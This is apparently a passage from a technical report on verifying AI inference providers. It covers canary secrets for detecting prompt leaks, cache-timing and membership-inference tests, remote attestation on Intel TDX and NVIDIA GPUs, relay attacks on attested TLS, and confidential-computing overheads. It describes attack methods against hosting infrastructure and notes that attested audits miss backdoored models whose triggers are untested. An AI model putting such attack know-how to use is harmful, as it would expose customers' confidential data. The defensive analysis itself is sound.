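If every planted secret leaks and thieves use 0.1% of them, a customer who planted 3,000 has about a 95% chance of an alarm (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If only 1% leak, the customer needs to plant about 300,000 for the same chance.

Even Moore's experiment could have missed a leak. He sent nearly two million requests over about 2,000 routes, or roughly 1,000 per route if he spread them evenly. If a route leaked every secret and thieves used 0.1% of them, the chance of triggering an alarm would have been only 63%.

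If 3,000 secrets produce no alarm, the customer can be fairly confident that ℓu is below 0.1%. But ℓ itself could still be high, because every secret may have leaked to someone who rarely uses them.

Thieves are also unlikely to use each planted secret independently of the others. A thief who steals a database may try every key in it, in which case a few planted keys would be enough, or may try none, in which case planting more wouldn't help. A customer who stops watching after a week could also miss later activity, since Dragos saw visits to some addresses months after a single request.

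If nobody uses the leaked secrets in a way the customer can see, u is zero and so is the chance of an alarm, however many secrets the customer plants. This is usually the case when an employee reads prompts out of curiosity, a provider stores them on disk, or a company trains a model on them. Training software processes an AWS key as text and would not normally log in with it.

Customers can raise u by choosing bait that suits the suspected misuse. An AWS key attracts thieves who want computing power or data, and a link may attract automated scanners. An email address that exists nowhere else could reveal someone who sells contact lists. A company can also put a different pattern of invisible characters in each copy of a document to trace a leaked copy to one request. It would first have to find the leaked copy, and retyping or reformatting the text may remove the pattern.

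### Leaks through shared prompt caches

A stranger can also learn about a customer's prompt without getting a copy, by guessing how the prompt begins and timing the reply from a shared cache, as described earlier.

Suppose a company repeatedly sends a standard set of instructions followed by its planned bid for a contract. A rival who knows the instructions could try one price after another and look for an unusually fast response. The rival's own request puts the text in the cache, so the rival must wait before testing the same price again to get a reliable result. The attack gets much harder if the secret is long or comes after text that the rival can't guess. Caches often store text in blocks, so a guess may also have to match a whole block.

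The late-2024 audit by Gu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found shared caches at seven providers. A customer can run a similar check with two accounts. The customer sends a long random text from the first account, sends the same text from the second, and compares the second response time with those for new random texts of the same length. Traffic also affects response times, so the test has to be repeated many times. If responses to the repeated texts are consistently faster, the accounts share a cache. The test can reveal this weakness but not whether anyone has exploited it, because the victim of a guessing attack sees nothing unusual.

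Caching has since become more common. *CacheProbe* (2026) notes that many implementations remain vulnerable to timing attacks, and that some disclose cache use in the data returned with an answer, so an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. It also examines whether OpenRouter's design weakens the separation that providers promise. A provider may keep a separate cache for each account, but if a gateway sends many customers' requests through its own account, the provider can't tell those customers apart.

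Customers can protect themselves by starting each prompt with a fresh random string, which a stranger would have to guess before guessing anything else. But their own prompts then no longer match one another, so they lose the speed and any discount that caching offers.

Zhou and colleagues cite research that inferred the content of encrypted answers from the sizes of the data packets that carried them. The attacker must be able to observe the network traffic, and as with cache timing, the customer sees no sign of the attack.

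### Testing whether a model trained on a customer's text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses surprisal, the measure of improbability introduced earlier. Training on a text usually lowers its surprisal, so an unusually low value suggests that the model was trained on it.

It is hard to decide what counts as unusually low surprisal. A standard contract clause has low surprisal in any good language model because thousands of public contracts contain something similar. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50 of 1,000 documents even if the company had trained on none of them. A large model may also train on each document only once or twice, which lowers the document's surprisal only slightly.

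A customer can avoid the first problem by generating 1,000 random strings of the same length in advance, including one chosen at random in its prompts, and keeping the other 999 private. When the provider releases a new model, the customer measures the model's surprisal on all 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the string in the prompts, that string has only a one-in-1,000 chance of having the lowest surprisal, so that result would be strong evidence of training. The customer can also plant several strings and check whether they all rank unusually low.

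The result is much less informative when the string ranks in the middle. The company may have removed random-looking text from the prompts or rewritten them before training, or the model may not have memorised a string it saw only once. Repeating the string in many prompts makes memorisation more likely, but also makes the string easier for the company to notice and remove.

The test also needs probabilities for text that the customer supplies, and many services don't return them. The customer could instead give the model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. The model would be very unlikely to answer correctly by chance, but it may be unable to reproduce a string it was trained on.

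Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that other parts of a service, such as filters on training data, questions and answers, can make membership inference much more effective than it is with the model alone. For example, if a service blocks answers that repeat its training data word for word, a customer could get the model to repeat a private document and see whether the answer is blocked.

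A positive result still doesn't show who broke a promise. An intermediary may have sold its logs to another developer, in which case the customer would have to test models from companies it has never dealt with. A positive result would also come too late to undo the harm, since, according to Help Net Security, there is no practical way to remove one person's information from a trained model.

The same approach works for examples that a customer uploads to a fine-tuning service. The customer's fine-tuned model should recognise strings planted in those examples, but the provider's general models should not.

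### What customers can withhold or disguise

Customers can reduce the harm from undetected misuse by sending less data. Passwords and access keys are the easiest to remove, because many have a recognisable format that software can find and delete. Network Security Magazine recommends removing them before a request leaves the customer's systems. A filter at the router would hide them from the provider but not from the router itself.

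These filters miss sensitive text that doesn't look like a key, such as a merger plan or an unusual medical history. They also help little if an AI agent can open confidential files and send their contents in a different form. Limiting which files the agent can open is safer than trying to catch everything it sends. Keys that expire within minutes would also limit the damage, because the thieves in Moore's experiment took up to several hours to try some of the stolen keys.

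A customer can replace names with placeholders and put the real names back when the answer arrives. A contract between "Company A" and "Company B" is as easy to summarise as the original. But someone who knows the industry may recognise the parties from the price, the date and the product. Removing these too would protect the parties better, but the summary would then omit the most important terms.

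The model has to process any information the task depends on, and ordinary encryption protects that information only until it reaches the server. Confidential computing aims to protect it while the model processes it. A customer can also run the model on its own machines, which is expensive, or deal directly with one large provider. Dealing directly removes the resellers and routers that caused some of the leaks in Moore's experiment, but the customer still can't see what the provider does with the prompts.

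## What remote attestation proves

Remote attestation gives a customer evidence of which software a cloud server loaded, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the provider's word. A chip in the server signs a record of that software with a key the provider should not be able to access, and the customer checks the signature. The record identifies the software, but the customer still has to find out whether it is trustworthy and whether it is the software answering their requests.

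### From a key in the chip to a released secret

RFC 9334, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, names the parties to this procedure. The attester, the machine whose software is in question, produces evidence. The verifier examines the evidence and passes its findings to the relying party, who decides whether to trust the machine. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware. A reference value provider supplies the hashes the evidence should contain. One party can hold several roles, so a customer that checks evidence with its own software is both verifier and relying party.

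*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of machines on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, describes the attestation procedure for TDX, Intel's technology for running a whole virtual machine inside a TEE.

1. During manufacture, Intel burns two secret keys into each processor. The attestation key, which signs evidence, derives from one of them. A chain of certificates connects the attestation key to Intel's root certificate.
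2. As the virtual machine starts, each component hashes the next one before running it. The hashes go into registers that software can add to but cannot reset.
3. The customer sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The evidence must contain this number. As *SinClave* (2023) explains, the nonce shows that the evidence is fresh, so an attacker cannot reuse evidence from a time when the machine was clean.
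4. The virtual machine asks the processor for a report of its measurements and adds up to 64 bytes of its own, such as the nonce or the hash of a key. A small program outside the virtual machine signs the report with the attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value.
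6. The relying party applies its own policy. It might reject a machine that allows debugging or lacks a firmware update, even if every signature is valid.
7. If the relying party is satisfied, it releases a secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights or the prompt itself.

The registers are what make the start-up record hard to fake. When component c loads, a register changes from R to

R′ = H(R ‖ H(c)),

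where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Malicious software that starts third is already in the record by the time it runs. It can add further entries, but it can't restore the value that an honest start would have produced, because it would have to find an input with a chosen hash.

### Proving that a named model answers

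Suppose the company that sends out contracts to be summarized wants proof that the summaries come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Matching the known hash of Meta's weights is not enough, because any layer beneath or around the weights can change the answers or copy the contracts.

| What has to be measured | Who can supply the expected hash | What could happen if nobody checked it |
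|---|---|---|
| The processor's TEE software | Chip maker | The isolation might not hold |
| The virtual machine's firmware | Cloud company | The firmware could start another operating system and record a false hash for it |
| Kernel, start-up files and start-up options | Whoever built the system image | The operating system could copy prompts |
| Disk contents, including the serving code | Whoever built the image, or anyone who can rebuild it from source | The serving code could keep prompts or pass them to another model |
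| Weights | The model's publisher | The provider could serve a different model |
| Settings | Provider, with the customer's agreement | A hidden system prompt or compression could change the answers |
| The accelerator's firmware and security mode | Accelerator maker | The accelerator could run with its protections off |

In the design that Cai and colleagues describe, the hardware signs measurements of the kernel, the start-up files and the start-up options. A small program among the start-up files then checks the disk, and the serving program on the disk, rather than the processor, hashes the weights. The customer therefore has to know that the serving program really does this, so Cai and colleagues require its source code to be public, though the weights can stay private.

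Settings are easy to overlook. Some serving software can compress weights while loading them, so the file on disk could match Meta's hash while the customer receives answers from a 4-bit copy. The measured configuration has to rule out this compression, and the software must not let an operator override the configuration later.

A valid quote shows that a suitable machine exists somewhere. To show that the customer is connected to it, the program inside the TEE generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the quote's 64-byte field. The customer then encrypts its contract so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. An ordinary gateway that decrypts requests before passing them on would make the contract readable outside the TEE.

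The processor's quote also does not cover the accelerator, which performs most of the model's computation. NVIDIA's H100 can produce its own signed evidence, but a dishonest provider could combine a genuine processor quote with evidence from a GPU in another machine, so a verifier also needs proof that both come from the same machine.

### What CENSUS could check on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to build the whole chain in April 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. Intel's service for checking both chips together did not work there at the time, so the researchers linked the two sets of evidence by hand using one certificate.

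The client program sent the server a nonce. The server created a key pair and a certificate, then obtained a processor quote containing the nonce and the certificate's hash. The client checked the quote, opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server presented the same certificate. Over that connection, the server confirmed that the GPU's confidential mode was on and returned a signed token describing the GPU. The client checked the token with NVIDIA's attestation service and uploaded its work only after all these checks.

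In this arrangement the server, not the client, chose the nonce for the GPU. The client relied on the server's program to request evidence from the GPU that was actually attached. That is reasonable if the processor's quote covers the program, but a gap in the processor's evidence also weakens the GPU's evidence.

| Component | What CENSUS could establish |
|---|---|
| Intel's quote-signing program | Rebuilding it from public source code gave the expected hash |
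| Start-up registers | One matched a value calculated in advance; CENSUS did not calculate another, which varies more |
| The virtual machine's firmware | Google's tool reproduced the hash, but Google had not published the source code |
| Intel's TDX module, which enforces the isolation | The quote contained its hash, but outsiders had no means of rebuilding it, and the field for its signer was empty |
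| GPU firmware | The GPU's report included its hash |
| GPU driver | The GPU's report did not cover it |
| GPU "ready" state, required before work can run | The GPU's report did not cover it |

The driver sets up the encrypted session between the processor and the GPU, so a malicious driver could interfere with that session while the GPU correctly reported that its own firmware was genuine. The customer has to check the driver through the processor's measurements instead.

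The customer can confirm that the machine runs the firmware and TDX module that Google or Intel released, but can't find out what that software does. CENSUS points out that Intel can obtain the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so it could produce a valid quote for a tampered-with machine. CENSUS considers this unlikely. The machines were a preview, and the companies may have closed some of these gaps since.

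### Whether attestation closes the verification gap

Cai and colleagues' case for attestation has four premises:

1. The hardware prevents the provider from reading or changing what runs inside the TEE, and signs only true measurements.
2. The measurements cover everything that determines the answers.
3. The customer knows which measurements are correct.
4. The customer's connection ends inside the measured software.

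If all four are true, the answers come from the promised model. The provider can't escape detection by using a different model for only 5% of requests, because the customer checks the software behind each connection instead of sampling answers. An 8-bit copy, which the statistical tests often missed, has a different hash from the original. Recognising an auditor wouldn't help the provider either, since every customer can demand the same evidence.

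Cai and colleagues call TEEs "a technical path to provable integrity" but name adoption by providers as the main obstacle. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one H100 GPU with and without a TEE, and found that the TEE reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests. They did not try to cheat the attested service, so the experiment is evidence that attestation slows the model only slightly, but not that it is secure.

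How convincing remote attestation is depends on whom the customer distrusts, because it replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. The chip maker gains much less from secretly substituting a model, but researchers have extracted signing keys from supposedly protected hardware, and customers have few independent assessments to rely on. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology lacks security certifications, but still values it as an additional layer of defence.

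The CENSUS results cast more doubt on whether measurements are complete and whether customers know what the correct measurements should be. A careful provider could fix the omissions. The following cases are harder to fix, because an attestation report can be valid in every respect even when the model is bad.

### A backdoored model with the right hash

Attestation cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the weights before their publisher released them, because the hosted weights still have the same hash as the published ones. But if a customer scans the published weights, attestation lets them apply the results to the hosted service.

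When a model's weights are private, an auditor can run the scan or safety test inside a TEE. Attestable Audits, a 2025 proposal, uses this arrangement to let a model company and an auditor work together without having to trust each other or share the company's weights or the auditor's questions.

After a test program runs on a model, the hardware can sign evidence covering a hash m of the model and its settings, a hash t of the test program and its questions, and the result r. When the customer later connects to the service, the service's evidence contains a hash m′ of the model and settings it is running. The test result applies to that service only if m = m′.

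Kadadekar's experiments showed that a compressed copy of a model may refuse far fewer dangerous requests than the original, so the hash has to include the settings. The hardware will sign a clean test result for a backdoored model if the test questions never include the trigger.

### A change after the measurement

Start-up measurements describe what the machine loaded. An intruder who later exploits a bug in the serving software may leave the registers unchanged, because they record only what the hardware or software adds to them. Flipping bits in accelerator memory could alter the loaded weights without changing the weight file or its hash.

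A new quote would reveal that the machine had restarted with different software, but not necessarily that an intruder had taken over software already running, since the start-up hashes would be the same. Providers can reduce this risk by keeping the measured software small, checking disk contents each time the machine reads them, restarting machines often, and repeatedly hashing the weights in memory. All these safeguards must be part of the measured software, or the customer has no evidence that the provider uses them.

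A provider that updates its serving code every week also changes the expected hash every week. A customer who approves each new hash without looking at what changed gains little from attestation.

### A closed model's unknown hash

For a closed model, the customer has no published weights to hash. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one set of weights and checking that their hash never changes. This can reveal a substitution made after the first check but not one made before it, and tracking a service's answers has the same limitation.

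If the developer published a hash of the model's weights, customers could check whether an intermediary or cloud company is running the model it claims to run. If customers suspect the developer, the hash is useful only after an independent party has examined those weights, which is another use for an attestable audit.

### A verifier run by the vendor

Checking a quote takes some expertise, so Intel and NVIDIA offer services that do it. The customer submits the evidence and gets back a signed token with the findings. According to CENSUS, a customer who accepts Intel's token without comparing it with the original quote is trusting the service instead of the hardware. Its researchers did find a bug, which they reported to Intel and did not attribute to ill intent.

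Instead of depending on Intel's checking service, a customer can download Intel's certificates and revocation lists and check the quote independently. The customer still relies on Intel to vouch for the hardware. Independent checking matters more when a cloud company runs the verifier for its own machines, as often happens, because the customer must otherwise trust the company that attestation was supposed to check.

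### Public build logs and outside inspection

Anyone who compares hashes needs to know which ones to expect. A provider can supply a list, but a hash on it could belong to software that copies every prompt. The customer needs a way to link each hash to software that outsiders can examine.

Unmitigated Risk, a security commentator's blog, describes how Apple publishes the builds of Private Cloud Compute, which runs the larger models behind Apple Intelligence. Apple records every production build in a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can quietly change or remove an entry. Users' devices send requests only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple also provides a virtual research environment in which outsiders can run and study the software.

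If an intruder at Apple installed a build that copied prompts, devices would refuse to send prompts to it unless the intruder published it in the log, where researchers could find it. The same applies to a build meant for a single victim, provided that everyone sees the same log. The log doesn't prevent a malicious build from running, and somebody has to examine the entry to discover it, perhaps long after the build has copied the prompts.

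*OpenPcc* (2026) criticizes this design because Apple publishes the finished software but only part of the source code and of the build process. Outsiders can inspect the programs but can't rebuild them and confirm that they get the same hash. A reproducible build, in which the same source always produces identical files, would let them study readable source code instead of compiled programs.

The other criticism is that Apple makes the chips, certifies them and operates the service. If Apple's certification system endorsed a false measurement, a device would receive a hash that matched the log while the server ran different software. Publishing more software would not solve this, because devices would still rely on Apple to vouch for the hardware.

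*OpenPcc* proposes an open alternative built from Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100, so that neither chip maker is also the service provider. It combines the evidence from both chips and the server's public key in one token. The customer's software checks the token's signature, its contents and the key before encrypting a request. A gateway can then choose a server and forward the request, but cannot read it. The server erases the prompt and its key-value cache before returning the answer. A relay run by a separate company hides who sent the request.

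The gateway stores and reuses tokens to save time. Storing them for longer makes the service faster, but the customer then checks older evidence.

*OpenPcc* also compares its design with six others on seven properties, including reproducible builds and separation between the provider and whoever vouches for the hardware. It is the only design to get full marks, but its developers chose the criteria. The grades are also not entirely consistent. Google's Private AI Compute gets full marks for separation, although the paper criticises Google for controlling both the service and the hardware's certification. Still, the comparison shows how little outsiders can check in the other designs. Google had published neither source code nor finished programs for its design, and Anthropic had published only a high-level description.

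### Releasing keys only to approved machines

Attestation doesn't protect customers who forget to check it. Encrypting something the service needs, and releasing the key only after the check succeeds, makes the check unavoidable. A customer who supplies weights to a managed endpoint could encrypt them this way to stop a tampered server from loading them.

CENSUS compares two arrangements for encrypted disks. In one, a separate key broker holds the key and sends it to the virtual machine after checking the machine's attestation evidence. The owner can later tell the broker to stop releasing the key, but the machine can't start if the broker is unreachable. In the other, the virtual machine creates its own key and seals it so that only the same machine in the same measured state can recover it. This needs no network connection, but nobody outside the machine can revoke the key after a compromise.

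Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for attested key release that the confidential computing company OPAQUE has released. A model's developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet. To get the decryption key, the machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. It must then send evidence that includes the challenge, a measurement of the running software, and a key for receiving the decryption key. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that software can use it.

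The standard mainly protects developers from the companies that run their models, but customers could benefit too, since an altered server would not get the key. The developer can also withdraw access later by refusing new key requests, but that would not remove weights that a machine had already decrypted.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with artificial attestation evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the logic of the procedure but skip cryptographic verification of the GPU, so passing them doesn't show that any particular machine is secure.

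### Diversion and relay attacks

TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections, uses a certificate to establish who runs a server, while attestation establishes what software the server runs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that valid proofs of both are not enough if they come from different machines. Attested TLS is meant to combine the two proofs in one connection.

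Some attestation protocols prove what software a server runs but not whose server it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so an attacker who controls part of the network can divert a customer's connection to any machine in the world that runs the same software in a TEE.

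Diverting customers to another machine can be dangerous even if it runs identical software. An attacker could buy a server, install the provider's open-source serving code, and break the TEE's protection with physical access to the hardware. Customers diverted there would still see the expected measurements. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could be used against every connection of this kind. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that the danger comes from machines that attackers can physically reach. Publishing serving code makes this attack easier to prepare, though it also makes the code easier to inspect.

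CENSUS's setup appears to have the same weakness. Its server signed its own certificate, so the client could confirm that the expected software held the key but not that the machine belonged to Google.

In a relay attack, the attacker doesn't need to run the software at all. The simplest version works when the evidence contains only the customer's nonce:

1. The customer connects to the attacker, believing it to be the provider, and sends a nonce.
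2. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine machine.
3. The genuine machine returns valid evidence containing the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the evidence to the customer, who accepts it and sends a prompt that the attacker can read.

Including the server's public key in the evidence blocks this form of the attack, because the attacker lacks the matching private key. If that key leaks, the attack works again. The publicly catalogued flaw CVE-2026-33697 involves this leaked-key attack on Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The attacker first has to extract a temporary private key, for example through physical access or by observing side effects of the computation. No patch was available when the flaw was catalogued in March 2026.

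Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for a general solution. They used ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a connection. A secure method must satisfy this condition for every piece of evidence e and all keys x and y:

if the customer accepts e on a connection with key x, and the genuine machine issued e on a connection with key y, then x = y.

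None of the seven methods met this requirement for the key that encrypts the customer's data. All of them send the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The server has not yet proved its identity at that point, so the evidence may be tied to an impostor's connection.

The flaw affected several systems besides Cocos AI. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* names Contrast from Edgeless Systems, software from Privasys, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Sardar's talk summary, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, adds that Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the relay attacks.

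How serious the flaw is depends largely on how likely the temporary key is to leak. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and its discoverers call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. *TEE Anchor* describes designs that put the server's certificate in the evidence as robust against relays. The two views differ less than they seem, because a relay against such a design requires the private key. However, attestation is meant to help customers who don't fully trust the machine's operator, and operators have physical access, which makes extracting a key easier.

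The discoverers' main fix is to complete an ordinary TLS handshake, including checking the server's certificate, before requesting evidence. The evidence then includes a value derived from that connection's secrets, so it is useless on another connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) urges developers to switch to this method immediately. The document is a draft by individuals, not an IETF position, and formal analysis of the proposed replacement was still under way.

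*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes TLSLatch, which also ties evidence to each connection while checking the server's identity separately. Providers can add it without changing their applications or certificates. *TEE Anchor* adds proof of which organisation owns the machine. A customer could then reject an attacker's server even if it runs the right software, but would have to trust the named organisation to keep attackers away from its hardware.

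Adoption of fixes has been uneven. The researchers first reported the relay flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025, nearly six months before the public entry appeared. One vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn in July 2026, and on 4 September Privasys switched to post-handshake attestation. According to the researchers' analysis that month, Meta's system and Contrast were still vulnerable.

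## Confidential computing on CPUs and accelerators

A signed report on a machine's software gives little assurance if the operator can read or change that software's memory afterwards. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), originally on the main processor and more recently on the accelerator too.

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (outsiders can't read the customer's contract or the model's weights), integrity (they can't change either one unnoticed) and availability (the service keeps running). Confidential computing is meant to provide the first two against anyone who controls the host, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, but it doesn't guarantee availability. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025)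 points out that a malicious hypervisor can still cut off a virtual machine's network or a GPU's power.

NVIDIA also claims protection against basic physical attacks, such as recording the traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not against sophisticated ones.

### How SEV-SNP and TDX keep the hypervisor out

An ordinary hypervisor can read a virtual machine's memory and control which physical memory its addresses map to. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are designed to prevent both.

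Encryption prevents a hypervisor that copies a protected virtual machine's memory from reading the data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each protected virtual machine its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.

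But a hypervisor could still tamper with data it can't read. For example, if a service removes a former employee's access rights, the hypervisor could restore them by putting back an older encrypted copy of the same page of memory. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and the page's address within that machine. The processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a protected page and raises an error if a page has moved. AMD's earlier SEV lacks this protection, so NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP for use with its GPUs.

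On Intel processors, the address tables for private memory are kept by the TDX module, the program that CENSUS could identify but not rebuild. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter, and the hypervisor has to call it to add or remove a page.

Both designs still rely on the hypervisor to schedule the virtual machine and connect it to disks and networks. The virtual machine sets aside some shared memory for this, and must encrypt anything sensitive before putting it there.

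### Protected mode on NVIDIA GPUs

A GPU needs the weights and the prompt in readable form, so protecting the processor alone is not enough. NVIDIA introduced a protected mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. It works only with a protected virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur and Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU starts:

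1. An administrator switches the mode on, and the setting takes effect at the next reset.
2. Several small security processors on the GPU start in sequence. They run only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature.
3. A hardware firewall closes most of the GPU's control registers and most of its memory to the host.
4. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU. Both sides derive their encryption keys from it.
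5. The virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report and marks the GPU as ready. Until then, the GPU accepts no work.
6. Before another tenant gets the GPU, it deletes the keys and wipes its memory. This is meant to prevent leaks like LeftoverLocals.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a shared area called a bounce buffer. The driver encrypts the contract in private memory and copies the result to the buffer. The GPU fetches it, decrypts it and stores it in protected memory. The summary returns the same way. The host can read the buffer, but the data there is encrypted.

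Each transfer turns data P into ciphertext C and a tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, i, P),

where K is the key and i is a number that changes with every message. Because i changes, the same contract looks different each time the driver sends it. The receiver keeps its own count of i and recalculates T. If somebody has altered the message or replayed an old one, the tags don't match and the transfer fails.

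The software must replace the key K before it runs out of values for i. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this as automatic. But release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) list key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell and in the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. Customers using the eight-GPU mode had to restart their virtual machines to get new keys.

NVIDIA also turns off the GPU's debugging port and limits the server's remote-management chip to reading little more than the card's health. It disables the performance counters too, because patterns of activity could reveal something about the work. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

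### What each generation encrypts

Gu and colleagues state that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. It relies on the firewall instead, because the memory sits in the same package as the chip and an attacker would have to open the package to probe it. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "GPU memories", which could mean that the GPU encrypts everything it stores. The phrase probably refers to the keys that protect transfers, because their description of the bounce buffer says that the GPU decrypts data before processing it.

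Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts traffic to its external memory chips depends on the product. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 does. The notes describe the B200 in almost the same words but omit the sentence about this encryption. The B200 therefore probably leaves this traffic unencrypted, like the H100, though NVIDIA doesn't say so explicitly.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. Eight Hopper GPUs can serve one protected virtual machine, but the data crosses NVLink unencrypted, so someone able to tap the links could read it. Blackwell has dedicated encryption hardware for the links, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* A user there later confirmed that eight B200s worked with NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

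| GPU | Traffic with the CPU | GPU memory | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Encrypted | Readable inside the package, behind a firewall | Unencrypted |
| B200 | Encrypted | Probably the same as the H100 | Encrypted with newer drivers |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Encrypted | Only one GPU per protected virtual machine in the August 2025 release |

The August 2025 driver release allowed only one B200 per protected virtual machine, so a provider that hasn't updated its driver may offer much less than the chip supports. For the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected area covering 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

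### What remains closed to outside review

Researchers have had to reconstruct much of this design from the outside. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) attribute this to missing specifications, closed software and the design's complexity. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers and some attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and the driver that ordinary programs use remain closed. The researchers couldn't establish which of two security processors signs the GPU's report, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents identify different ones.

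In their 2025 paper, Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's main control area from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value, compared with only 0.02% in protected mode. No public document explains what the 1,042 positions still readable in protected mode do.

The team also found unprotected information around the encrypted data. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not their headers, from which an attacker can sometimes infer the type of command. The headers are spread through a large memory, but an attacker can locate them using a table of their addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so the attacker can find it by scanning for a page that begins with the page's own address. The time a transfer takes also gives some indication of its size.

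None of these leaks exposed prompts or weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA. The team's slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that the technology protects bulk data but not always the context around it.

### Why answering is cheap and training can be slow

Published measurements on the H100 show that confidential computing slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, which is consistent with the 2.9% that Cai and colleagues measured. For Blackwell, NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. NVIDIA also ran a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 system, with Intel's TDX on the processor, and compared output with protection on and off.

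| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Every answer was 1,024 tokens long. Only two of the 14 tests reached 98% of normal output, but the average loss was still modest, at 3.9%. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among the things it measured, but the results table leaves it out.

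The tests also used serving software with recent changes. Some software times different versions of a calculation on the GPU to choose the fastest, but protected mode disables the usual timing function. The changes included another way to time calculations, so a provider with older software might lose more speed.

NVIDIA gives two main causes for the loss. Protection adds a delay each time the processor hands work to the GPU, and it reduces the speed at which data can move between them. Suppose a job normally takes T seconds, hands over work k times and moves D bytes. If protection adds c seconds to each handover and cuts the transfer speed from b to b′, the job takes longer by a share of roughly

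[kc + D(1/b′ − 1/b)] / T,

provided that the GPU can't do other work during the delays.

This share is small when a GPU receives little data and computes for a long time. An 8,192-token prompt takes up about 33 kilobytes if each token is a four-byte number. The weights are far larger, but they normally move to the GPU only once, before the first request.

Distributed training, in which several GPUs train one model together, has shown far larger slowdowns. After each step, the GPUs have to combine their corrections to the weights. For a model with eight billion weights and 16-bit corrections, that is 16 gigabytes. With a common method, each of four GPUs sends

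2 × (3/4) × 16 = 24 gigabytes

per step, more than 700,000 times the size of the long prompt. If the GPUs can't trust the links between them, the sender has to encrypt all of it and the receiver has to check and decrypt it. Without dedicated hardware, this can take much longer than the calculations.

At least in the August 2025 release, protected mode was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Data sent between machines during training therefore had to take a longer route.

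Two speed figures are therefore comparable only if both systems protect the same things. Eight Hopper GPUs may appear fast in confidential computing mode partly because the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell's link encryption should narrow the performance gap for training, but NVIDIA's published test measured only inference.

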